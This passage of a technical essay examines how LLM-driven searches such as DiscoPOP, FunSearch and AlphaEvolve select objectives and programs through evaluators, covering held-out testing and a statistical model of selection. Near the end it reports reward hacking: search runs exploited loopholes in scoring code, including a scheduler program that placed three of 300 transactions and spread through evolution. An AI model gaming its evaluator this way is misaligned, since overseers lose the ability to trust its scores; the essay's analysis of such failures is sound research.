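| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 14.73% |

DBAQL scored highest on MT-Bench but did worse than plain DPO on AlpacaEval. DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven discovered losses on MT-Bench and third on AlpacaEval. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of these losses is about 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

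That figure is calculated from the published tables and is weak evidence. With only seven losses, its rough 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 0.8. The losses' MT-Bench scores all lie within 0.08 of each other, less than the gap between the two nearly identical DPO runs above. Because all seven came from the top of the MT-Bench ranking, the correlation across the full hundred could well be higher. MT-Bench may be good at identifying bad losses but of little use for ranking the best ones.

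DBAQL had the highest MT-Bench score in the search, but Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP. After the search ended, they used the other tasks as a second set of evaluators and found that PADLL and DiscoPOP did consistently well. They chose DiscoPOP for its performance and its unconventional properties. This was sensible, and it produced a better choice than the MT-Bench ranking alone. But the other tasks no longer count as a held-out test of DiscoPOP, since the group used them to select it.

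The second evaluator, AlpacaEval, was not very independent either, because it also relies on a GPT-4 judge. So does the group's test on summaries of Reddit posts, where their own DPO run had the best length-controlled win rate against human-written summaries, at 82.8%. DiscoPOP followed at 81.9%, and AQFL, which led on AlpacaEval, reached only 76.2%. Only the film-review test used a different kind of scorer, a sentiment classifier, and DiscoPOP generally beat DPO there at moderate values of $\beta$.

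The size of DiscoPOP's advantage depends on the DPO model used for comparison. Against GPT-4's reference answers on AlpacaEval, DiscoPOP won 14.78% of comparisons, two percentage points more than the group's own DPO run but level with the official DPO model's 14.73%, with standard errors of about 0.7. Against the starting model's answers, DiscoPOP won 65.2%, compared with 63.3% for the group's DPO run and 59.9% for the official model.

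The group could have used another evaluator without extra work. During training, they measured how often each model ranked the better answer first on preference pairs outside the training data. DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy of the four losses for which they plotted it, so a search that selected losses by this measure would have had no reason to keep DiscoPOP.

### A search with a known reward

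In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) avoided judges by moving the search to MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple robots learn to move. Each task has a true reward, which the group used to generate preference pairs. In one setting, they also flipped some of the labels to imitate careless raters. The robots were trained without direct access to the reward, but the search used it as the evaluator.

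The search adjusted the weights of a small neural network that represented the loss, using trial and error rather than a language model. For each adjustment, the group tried 256 slightly different losses, trained an agent with each and averaged that agent's reward over 100 attempts. If each training run took half an hour, as in DiscoPOP, a single adjustment would occupy an eight-GPU machine for more than five days.

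In each setting, the best loss clearly beat every existing method Alfano and colleagues tested. The winning losses all kept training the model toward the preferred behaviour well after it had become more likely than the rejected one. DiscoPOP's exponential term does this too, though more mildly.

The group used what it had learned to design a new loss for language models by hand, rather than reusing a winning loss from the search. The new loss starts by imitating the preferred answers and gradually shifts to comparing preferred and rejected answers. The imitation part addresses a known weakness of DPO. Because $\rho$ is a difference, it can grow while both answers become less likely, and probability then moves to answers that no rater has seen. The new loss significantly outperformed existing methods on a language-model task. MuJoCo gave the search an evaluator that was exact and took little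 compute, but it evaluated a different problem, so people had to judge which lessons would transfer to language models.

### Later searches for post-training losses

Several groups have since had language models search for ways to train other language models, often on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Their usual baseline is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model being trained writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so a correct answer counts for more when few others in the group are correct.

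Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, let language models propose any change to GRPO training, including to its settings. The evaluator is the highest accuracy that a 1.5-billion-parameter model reaches within a fixed training time on the validation problems of MATH, a set of competition questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised this from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. It simplified GRPO by removing two devices that correct or limit each update, then tuned the settings carefully. The same validation problems guided the search, so the 69.4% is not a held-out result.

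*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes its benchmark results as "held-out", but its search used the same benchmarks for selection. Its system, POISE, used Gemini 3 Pro to write 63 variants of GRPO and evaluated them by a weighted average of six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models had not seen these benchmarks in training. The best variant raised the average from 47.8 to 52.5. More than two thirds of the gain comes from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, where the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, an increase of five problems.

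Xia and colleagues credit the gain partly to "analytic-variance scaling", which divides by $\sqrt{\overline{R^2}-\bar R^2}$, where $R$ is the reward and the bars denote averages over the group. This is the group's standard deviation, which GRPO already uses. The scaling was a real change from the variant's immediate parent, which had scaled over the whole batch, but the improvement over GRPO must come from something else, perhaps the stricter penalty for badly formatted answers, the changed entropy setting or chance.

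In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) returned to using a language-model judge, adding its rating of each proposed algorithm to accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DiscoPOP's judge rates the trained model's responses, but this one rates the algorithm itself, so a proposal can gain points for looking coherent before anyone has trained a model with it. After 300 rounds, ten algorithms had beaten GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues then tried promising ones on a 14-billion-parameter model and added tests in coding, finance and other fields. Three improved on GRPO in every field, which is better evidence than a higher score on the benchmarks that guided the search.

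*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) searches for losses that make a model forget part of its training data, for example because of copyright. A model with only 4 billion parameters writes the candidate losses. The evaluator bases half of its score on forgetting and half on keeping other abilities. The best losses differed considerably from one benchmark to another.

The forgetting half of the score rises as the model's answers about the forgotten material share less wording with the correct ones. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, a model that never saw the material gets 0.61 out of 1 on this measure, because even a guess shares some words with the right answer. The model trained with the discovered loss gets 1.00. If the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, the evaluator gives a higher score to a model that overshoots that goal than to one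 that meets it.

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general remedy for selection on a single set of benchmarks. Jakob Foerster, who co-supervised the DiscoPOP work, is a co-author. The paper's generator, DiscoGen, creates tasks in which an AI agent develops an algorithm, such as a loss function, on one group of datasets. The system then tests the algorithm on datasets the agent has never seen.

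Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight models as agents and found signs of overfitting to the development datasets. The standard human-written algorithms led the best agent by 98 Elo points on the development datasets and by 146 on the hidden ones, though the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that the increase could be partly noise. The ranking of algorithms also varied between datasets within the same task. In a further experiment, they had another model tune the agent's instructions. Instructions tuned on five tasks came first on the development datasets with a rating of 1063, but scored only 978 on the hidden ones. Instructions tuned on 30 tasks scored 1047 on the development datasets and 1067 on the hidden ones.

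## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the scoring code people write

Eureka and DiscoPOP search only for an objective, while FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, search for programs. Any objective in such a program is a function inside it, such as a rule for ranking options or a loss that a numerical search tries to reduce. The evaluator scores the whole program's output, and for mathematical problems the evaluator is usually very simple.

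### A priority function inside a greedy program

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) and tried it on the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many lists of $n$ digits as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so that no three of the lists add up to zero in every position when arithmetic wraps around at 3. For $n=2$, the answer is four of the nine lists. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to $n=6$, and a brute-force search at $n=8$ would have to consider around $3^{1600}$ possibilities.

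FunSearch builds such a set indirectly, using a short greedy program that people supply. The program starts with an empty set and keeps adding the list with the highest priority, skipping any that would complete a forbidden triple. The language model writes only the `priority` function, which assigns a number to each list. The evaluator runs the program and counts the lists in the set. In the notation used earlier, the priority function is $f$, the finished set is $A(f)$ and its size is $E$.

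Even a nonsensical priority function produces a valid set, though a small one, because the greedy program enforces the rule. The score is the set's size, which is also what mathematicians want to maximise, so there is almost no room for the kind of gap between score and intended goal that Eureka's kettle task had.

The search started from a function that gave every list the same priority. Each prompt contained two earlier functions, labelled versions 0 and 1 in order of score, and Codey, a Google model for writing code, completed version 2. A search used about a million of these completions. FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs and every four hours replaced the worse half of the populations with copies of the best programs from the rest. It also favoured shorter programs when choosing what to show the model, though length did not affect the score.

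At $n=8$, FunSearch found a set of 512 lists, larger than any such set known before. Only four of 140 runs reached that size. The researchers then simplified the code that produced the set by hand and obtained an explicit description of it.

Mathematicians measure the growth of the largest size $c_n$ by the capacity, the supremum of $c_n^{1/n}$ over all $n$. The new set implies a capacity of at least $512^{1/8}$, or about 2.18. Others had already proved a higher bound of 2.2180 using admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. So the group had FunSearch look for admissible sets too. It found one with 792 vectors, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers noticed in the winning program that the priority function treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three and that the resulting set was symmetric within each group. They restricted the next search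 to symmetric sets, with the evaluator still counting vectors. This made much larger cases feasible and raised the bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound is still far higher, at 2.756.

FunSearch's other main test, online bin packing, evolves a more practical scoring rule. Items arrive one at a time, and a program must place each in a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. The evolved function scores each bin, and the fixed program places the item in the bin with the highest score. The search began with best fit, a standard rule that chooses the fullest bin with enough room. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one rule on generated problems the size of those in the smallest benchmark set, OR1, and tested it on all four OR sets. They also evolved rules for items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling workloads. The table gives the percentage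 of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum.

| Rule | OR1 | OR2 | OR3 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First fit | 6.42 | 6.45 | 5.74 | 5.23 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Best fit | 5.81 | 6.06 | 5.37 | 4.94 | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| FunSearch | 5.30 | 4.19 | 3.11 | 2.47 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

This comparison, unlike the main Eureka one, has a held-out test, and the evolved rules' advantage grows on problems larger than those used in the search. The rules put an item in a nearly full bin only when it fits very tightly. Otherwise they usually choose a bin with more room, which avoids leaving small gaps that no later item will fill. Whether a gap gets filled depends on the sizes of later items, so a rule that does well on one distribution of sizes could do worse on another.

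FunSearch works best when evaluation is fast, the score shows degrees of improvement, and people can isolate one part of a program to evolve. In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave theorem proving as an example of a problem that does not fit, because they saw no way to score a partly successful proof finely enough.

### What AlphaEvolve's users supply

AlphaEvolve relaxed several of FunSearch's restrictions. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines in any programming language, and its evaluations can run for hours on many machines. It also needs thousands of samples rather than millions. The 2025 version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for speed and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better suggestions.

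In their overview figure, Novikov and colleagues assign "What?" to the human and "How?" to AlphaEvolve. The human provides the evaluation criteria, a starting solution and any useful background. The criteria are expressed as the scoring function $h$, a Python function called `evaluate`. The human also puts special comments around the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. In the paper's example, an image classifier, the network and its training settings are inside marked blocks and `evaluate` is outside them, so the proposal model can rewrite the classifier but not the test of its accuracy.

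The models usually propose each edit as a pair of passages, one to find in the current program and one to replace it with. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, tests the new program and adds it to its database. The database keeps separate populations of programs, as FunSearch does, and also uses a method based on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best program of each of many types. A program that is not the best overall can therefore survive and appear in a later prompt.

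The evaluator can test programs in stages. It runs each new program on small or easy cases first, and moves on to harder ones only if the program does well enough. This saves computation on plainly faulty programs, but a program that does poorly on the easy cases never reaches the hard ones, even if it would have excelled on them.

Users can ask for several scores even if they care about only one. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved the one that mattered. They suggest that programs that score well on different measures tend to be built differently, and that showing the models a wider variety of programs leads to more varied proposals. A language model can score qualities, such as simplicity, that are hard to measure with code.

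### The loss inside a matrix-multiplication search

AlphaEvolve's best-known result of 2025 concerned the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4-by-4 count to 49.

Methods of this type follow a common pattern. Write the 16 entries of each matrix as lists $a$ and $b$. Each multiplication $i$ takes a weighted sum of the entries of $a$ times a weighted sum of the entries of $b$, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. If $u_i$, $v_i$ and $w_i$ are the three lists of weights, a method with $r$ multiplications is correct when

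$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{ij}\,v_{ik}\,w_{il} = T_{jkl}\quad\text{for all } j,k,l$$

where $T_{jkl}$ is 1 if the product $a_jb_k$ belongs in entry $l$ of the answer and 0 otherwise. Finding the weights is known as tensor decomposition. With $r=48$ there are 2,304 unknown weights and 4,096 equations to satisfy.

A standard numerical approach begins with random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, the total squared error in these equations. AlphaEvolve received a simple program of this sort and could change nearly everything in it, including the loss. Novikov and colleagues print one evolved version, which took 15 mutations to reach. Its loss amounts to

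$$L = \lVert T + \varepsilon - \hat T \rVert^2 + \lambda D + \mu S$$

where $\hat T$ is the left-hand side of the equations above, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $D$ measures how far the weights are from whole or half numbers, and $S$ is their average squared size. The factor $\lambda$ starts at zero and varies during training, so the search can first move freely and later settle on exact values.

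Because of the noise, the program is solving slightly wrong equations at any moment. This can help a search escape from a poor solution, though it would make no sense as a definition of success. Other parts of the code don't do what their names or comments suggest. A step labelled "hallucination loss" replaces some weights with random numbers, supposedly to encourage exploration. But the code has already computed $\hat T$ by then, so the replacements affect only the penalties $D$ and $S$, in effect switching them off for a few weights at a time.

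For real weights, the term $D$ encourages only whole numbers, although its comment says it also encourages multiples of one half. One part of $D$ measures how far the real and imaginary parts of a weight each are from the nearest multiple of one half, and keeps the smaller distance. A real weight has an imaginary part of zero, so this distance is always zero. That leaves only the distance to the nearest whole number, which is largest when the weight is 0.5.

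None of this affects the evaluator, which doesn't use $L$. It runs the evolved program from many random starting points on a chosen set of matrix sizes and rounds every weight to the nearest whole or half number, so that a successful method is exact. The score consists of the fewest multiplications reached for each size and the share of starting points that reached that number. The share is useful because the count rarely changes. A program that finds a 49-multiplication method in 10% of its attempts is better than one that finds it in 1%, but counting multiplications alone would score them equally.

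With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. It also lowered the best known counts for 13 other sizes, for example from 66 to 63 for a 3-by-4 matrix times a 4-by-7 matrix, and matched the best known count of 23 for 3-by-3 matrices.

The new loss doesn't account for all of this, since the results were clearly worse when the group let AlphaEvolve evolve only the loss function and kept the rest of the program fixed. The idea of favouring whole numbers also came partly from the researchers, who had asked for near-whole solutions in the prompt. People thus supplied part of the method as well as the goal, and AlphaEvolve could not change what the evaluator counted.

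### After the 48-multiplication result

The 48-multiplication method is now mainly of historical interest, and it is not quite clear whether it was the first. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention an earlier announcement of a similar result. They also removed the need for complex numbers by finding an equivalent method with rational weights, using a change of coordinates that keeps the method valid and the number of multiplications the same.

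Reducing the number of multiplications matters most when the method is applied recursively. Each entry of a 4-by-4 matrix can be a large block, and the same method multiplies those blocks. A method with $r$ multiplications multiplies $n$-by-$n$ matrices in a number of operations proportional to $n^{\log_4 r}$.

| 4-by-4 method | Multiplications | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schoolbook | 64 | 3 |
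| Strassen's, applied twice | 49 | 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve's | 48 | 2.792 |
| Only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 | 47 | 2.777 |

The evaluator did not count additions, which affect the constant in front of $n^{\log_4 r}$. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) reduced this constant from 10.84 to 7.375 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* by cutting the additions and scalings from 315 to 204. The constant for a refined version of Strassen's method is 5.73. On these leading terms alone, the 48-multiplication method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about 24 million rows. If both methods first convert the matrices to a more convenient form, the constants are 5.67 and 5 respectively, and the threshold falls to about 4,500 rows. A search that scored total operations for ordinary matrix sizes might well have selected a different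 method.

This kind of evaluator also can't show that a record is final, because it only scores the examples it receives, and no example can prove that a better one doesn't exist. For 3-by-3 matrices, a method using 23 multiplications dates from 1976, and whether 22 would be enough remained an open question for decades. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that 22 is not enough, at least in arithmetic with only 0 and 1. For 4-by-4 matrices, *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) shows that any other 48-multiplication method must differ from the rational version in at least four of its products, apart from trivial rearrangements.

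The larger question was how low the exponent could go for any method, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes two AI-generated proofs from OpenAI. The first, released in October 2026, shows that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and other researchers have since re-proved it. The second, from November, shows that nothing lower is possible. OpenAI formalised the result, an exponent of exactly 2.25, in the proof assistant Lean.

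A 4-by-4 method would have to use only about 22.6 multiplications to reach an exponent of 2.25 by recursion, less than half of AlphaEvolve's 48. The October proof started instead from identities for multiplying polynomials. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), by Rafael Pass, turns that idea into explicit methods for $v$-by-$v$ matrices, with exponents arbitrarily close to 2.25. AlphaEvolve's evaluator gave credit only for a chosen set of small sizes, so an idea that helps only at large $v$ would have scored nothing.

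### A ranking rule for Google's data centers

Google's scheduler, Borg, has to decide which machine should run each incoming job. A poor choice can use up a machine's memory while many of its processors are idle, and no further job can then use them. Novikov and colleagues call these stranded resources. AlphaEvolve started from the ranking rule already in use and evolved a replacement:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

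Here $c$ is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. The code calls both "residuals", though that word suggests what is left over. Borg combines this score with other objectives to pick a machine.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, since the job would take half of each. One with 20 processors but only 10 gigabytes free scores about −9. The job would leave it with 18 free processors but only 2 gigabytes of memory. The large penalty comes from the two fractions in the formula, whose sum is smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal. The terms $c+m$ favour machines with plenty of room, so a machine with 20 processors and 80 gigabytes free would score highest of the three, at −2.2.

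This rule is an objective much as Eureka's rewards are. It scores each choice, and following it should lead to a good result that the score doesn't itself measure. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centers. The group then tested the rule on recent workloads the search had not used, deployed it across all the data centers and measured the effect. On average, it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

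These checks make the evidence stronger than for most objectives in this field. The held-out workloads guard against a rule that suits only the past data, and the measurements in service against a faulty simulator. The rule was also safe to try, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. Engineers can read the rule because it is so short, which was one reason Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

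The group used a similar split when searching for faster matrix code on Google's chips. Half of the matrix shapes collected from users guided the search, and the other half served as a test. The resulting rule for dividing up the work made the code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

### Sixty-seven mathematics problems

The 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve covered more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

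In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues followed this with a study of 67 problems, including many of the earlier ones, and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve again rediscovered the best known answer for most problems and improved on it for several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

For most problems the group had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for a construction, rather than asking it for one directly. Each program is given the best construction found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to search for a better one. Its score is that of the best construction it finds. One slow call to a language model can thus start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to score best early on, and more specialised ones later. A high score therefore reflects how well a program searches from a particular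 starting point, and the same program might do poorly from another.

The group used a second mode when they wanted a general formula. The program then had to produce a construction for any size, and the evaluator averaged its scores over many sizes. One such problem concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a space where each coordinate takes only $p$ values for a prime $p$. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found a construction with

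$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. At $p=5$ that is 53 of the 125 points. The result only slightly improves on earlier work, but the way the group confirmed it is interesting. The evaluator had tested a limited number of primes. Deep Think, another Google system, derived the formula and proved it, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned that proof into one that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

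For Nikodym sets, a close relative, the results depended heavily on what people put in the prompt. In such a set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and smaller is again better. In a plane with $q^2$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first saved only about $q\log q$ points compared with the whole plane. The group then added to the prompt that a saving of about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, without explaining how. AlphaEvolve quickly found constructions that saved a fixed fraction of that amount, and eventually the full amount. The hint changed what the model proposed, but the evaluator still measured the same thing. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated to analyse, but Terence Tao, one of the study's authors, simplified the idea by hand and found a better construction.

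The choice of scoring code also affected the results. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. The obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch, gives no credit for a near miss. The search was faster and more successful with a score based on the distances between the cylinders. As with Eureka's pen, a measure that exactly matched the goal guided the search poorly, but here people rewrote the evaluator instead of leaving the model to invent a better objective. Some runs also exploited loopholes in the scoring code instead of solving the problem.

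### An evaluator with security checks

By 2026, Google researchers were using AlphaEvolve on code where a mistake could expose private data. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied it to programs that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Such programs are extremely slow, so the score was speed on Google's TPU chips. Only candidates that passed correctness and security checks received a score.

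For one encryption scheme, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. For another, it used a hidden set of encrypted inputs with known outputs. Any change to the encryption settings also had to keep a standard level of security. The group also timed whole operations, because a faster component may not make the program faster if moving data is the bottleneck.

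AlphaEvolve reduced the time for bootstrapping, a central operation of the first scheme, from 10 milliseconds to 4 within 24 hours on 100 chips. The largest single gain came from deleting a conversion to an 8-bit format. The deletion is safe only because the inputs always lie between 0 and 255, a range the existing format can already represent. Two operations in the other scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

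The candidates here contain no objective. The speed measurement and the checks that people had written around it determined which candidates the search could keep. Random tests can't cover every input, so a programmer reviews the winning code before it goes into the library. Gorantala and colleagues would like a program to verify that the old and new code always behave the same, but describe this as an unsolved research problem.

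## Which objectives a fixed evaluator can select

Eureka, DiscoPOP, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have all produced code that few people would have written by hand. None of the four could have found a reason to maximise something other than its evaluator, however. The argument for this limit is short, and it doesn't depend on how capable the proposal model is:

1. The search keeps or drops a candidate $f$ according to its score, $E(A(f))$.
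2. When two candidates have the same score, the search has no grounds for preferring either one, however much they differ in other ways.
3. If winners reliably have some other good property, then either the property tends to go with a high score or the proposal model tends to write candidates that have it.
4. $E$ is not one of the candidates. The proposal model can write code for a different goal, but the search will score that code by $E$.

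The search can therefore find objectives that lead to a high score on $E$, but it can't replace $E$ with a different goal. Suppose GPT-4 had answered the running task with an excellent reward for graceful running. Eureka would have trained a humanoid with that reward and measured its speed. It would have selected the reward only if the humanoid ran faster than those trained with other rewards, and any grace would have been a side effect.

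When the model writes its candidates independently of one another, the point about other properties has an exact form. Let $Q$ be any property that the evaluator doesn't measure. Then

$$P(Q \mid \text{selected},\ E=e) = P(Q \mid \text{proposed},\ E=e)$$

If 30% of proposals with a given score are easy to read, a winner with that score has a 30% chance of being easy to read. In an evolutionary search, the model copies much of each proposal from earlier winners, so a property can also spread just because one of those winners happened to have it.

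For the argument to hold, $E$ has to include every rule that affects which candidates survive, such as FunSearch's preference for showing the model shorter programs. Some systems also let parts of the search itself change. Novikov and colleagues describe how AlphaEvolve can have its language model write new instructions for its own prompts and evolve them alongside the programs. EvoX, a newer system, evolves the rule by which it chooses programs to build on. Such changes can improve the search without changing its objective. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), for example, Oved, Pony and colleagues ran EvoX and two other systems with a fixed evaluator for each task.

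The limit applies only to which objectives a search selects. People can write a huge range of objectives as code, since any number a program can compute could serve as a reward. A language model can propose many of these, including rewards for grace, caution or economy of effort. People can also recognise a good result that they couldn't have specified, as the students did when they preferred the slower humanoid. But a search that scored speed would drop a reward for graceful running if the humanoid were slow, even if GPT-4 could easily write that reward and anyone who saw the result would think it good.

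A fixed target doesn't make the winning objectives predictable. Eureka's lopsided drawer reward and the hump in DiscoPOP's loss were both surprising, and there may be many equally strange ways to get a high score. These surprises concern how to reach the target rather than what the target should be. People may rethink what they want after seeing them, but they then have to write a new evaluator and start another search.

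### What makes an evaluator usable

According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it handles only problems for which someone can devise an automated evaluator. Many problems in mathematics and computing qualify, but in the natural sciences researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model's assessment of an idea, but in 2025 the group had not optimised it for this.

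Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria* requires current AlphaEvolve users to be able to translate the whole problem into code. This excludes problems whose data don't fit into a program's variables, such as protein structures, genomics, and image and video content, for which Google Cloud recommends specialised models. The problem should also be hard enough, so a linear or convex objective is "not a fit". Finally, users must be able to measure each proposed solution in a reasonable time, typically a few minutes. They can calculate the result directly, estimate it with a simulator or held-out data, or run load tests on real equipment.

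The time limit matters because even AlphaEvolve needs thousands of evaluations. At three minutes each, 5,000 evaluations take 250 hours on one machine and two and a half hours on a hundred. If each evaluation were a week-long laboratory test, 5,000 tests in a row would take 96 years. A large laboratory could run many tests at once, but an evolutionary search builds on earlier results, so it also needs many rounds in sequence. Fifty one-week rounds would take almost a year.

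Besides being automated and affordable, an evaluator has to produce a score that distinguishes degrees of success, as the pen-spinning task and the touching cylinders both showed. The score also has to agree with the intended goal. Google Cloud's three criteria don't cover this, so an evaluator could meet all three and still reward the wrong thing.

How much a passing score shows about the intended goal depends on the kind of test. For each kind of evidence, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) gives a claim that the evidence supports and a stronger one that it doesn't. A benchmark or proof checker can establish that a candidate meets the stated constraints, but not that it explains how something in the world works. A robotic laboratory can establish that a material met the chosen criteria, but not that the material is new or ready for use.

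The table sorts some goals from the easiest to grade to the hardest. The times are only rough.

| Intended goal | What an evaluator can score | Time per candidate | What the score can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A correct proof | Whether each step follows by formal rules | Seconds for a short proof | Whether the theorem matters or the proof explains anything |
| A better scheduling rule | Results on past workloads in a simulator | Minutes to hours | Conditions that the simulator leaves out |
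| A protein that works as a medicine | Whether it binds its target in a laboratory | Days to weeks | Its effects in a patient |
| A natural way of running | Which of two clips viewers prefer | Under a minute per viewer | The preferences of people nobody asked |
| A school reform that improves people's lives | Exam results a year later | Decades for the real outcome | Most of the outcome |

Objectives further down the list tend to take more resources to grade and to produce less agreement, but the two don't always go together. Taste takes few resources to grade, especially with a language-model judge, though it is hard to establish that the grades are right. Waiting for the school reform's real outcome would make the search impossibly slow, so the search would have to use an early indicator. The search's usefulness would depend on how closely the indicator tracked the outcome.

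### When the score is partly right

A simple model makes this dependence easier to judge. Suppose each candidate has a true value $V$, meaning how far it advances the intended goal, as well as a score $E$. Measure both in standard deviations above the average candidate, and assume they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. Then

$$V = rE + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is random variation with an average of zero that has nothing to do with the score. The search picks the candidate with the highest $E$. Since the score carries no information about $Z$, the $Z$ term averages out to zero, and the winner's expected true value is $r$ times the expected highest score. For 100 independent candidates, the highest score averages 2.51, so

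$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{winner}}] \approx 2.51\,r$$

| Candidates tried | Expected true value at $r=1$ | At $r=0.5$ | At $r=0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 is still useful. With 100 candidates, the top-scoring one is on average well above the typical proposal, though in about 8% of searches it is worse. A better evaluator can replace a lot of extra searching. Ten candidates ranked by a perfect score do better on average than 100 ranked by a score with $r=0.5$, and matching them with the weaker score takes more than 500.

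With $r=0$, selection does not improve the result. The expected value of zero means that the winner is expected to be no better than an average proposal. An average proposal may be acceptable if the proposal model is good, but one could get it without running the search.

In the same model, a score can be good at rejecting poor candidates but bad at ranking the best ones. If $r$ is 0.5 across all candidates, it is only about 0.23 among the top tenth by score, because their scores differ so little that other differences matter more. A similar effect may explain why DiscoPOP's best losses ranked in a different order on a second benchmark.

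The formula assumes that score and value are related in the same way at the highest scores as at ordinary ones. Reward hacking breaks this assumption. Suppose the score is exactly right for 99% of candidates, while the other 1% exploit a loophole that gives them a score of 6, although they are no better than average. The overall correlation is still 0.86, so the formula predicts a true value of 2.15 from 100 candidates and 2.78 from 1,000. But any candidate that uses the loophole outscores all the others. With ten candidates, the search probably won't find the loophole, and the winner's true value averages 1.39. With 100 it averages 0.92, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. More searching makes the result worse, but someone who had checked only the correlation on a small sample would expect it to help.

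Oved and colleagues found a real case in a task that involved scheduling 300 database transactions. The highest-scoring program got five times the baseline score by placing only three of them, and the evaluator accepted it. Such a program won in only three of the 120 runs on this task, but keeping the best result from many runs makes a rare fault likely to surface. Evolution can then multiply it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had reached its score. These candidates were clearly not independent, although the formula treats them as if they were.

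### Using several scores

Adding more scores can weaken the limit and improve a search considerably. If two scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value and share nothing else, their average has a correlation of 0.63 with it. Selecting on the average instead of one score raises the expected true value of the candidate chosen from 100 from 1.25 to 1.59. If the two scores make nearly the same errors and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the expected value rises only to 1.29. A second score helps most when it is wrong in different cases from the first, which is a reason to be cautious about combining benchmarks that use the same judge.

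A search can also keep the scores separate and maintain a diverse archive. If one score measures a robot's speed and another its energy use, the archive can keep a slow, energy-efficient robot that a search for speed alone would drop. Novikov and colleagues say that programs that excel on different scores each represent a different definition of "good".

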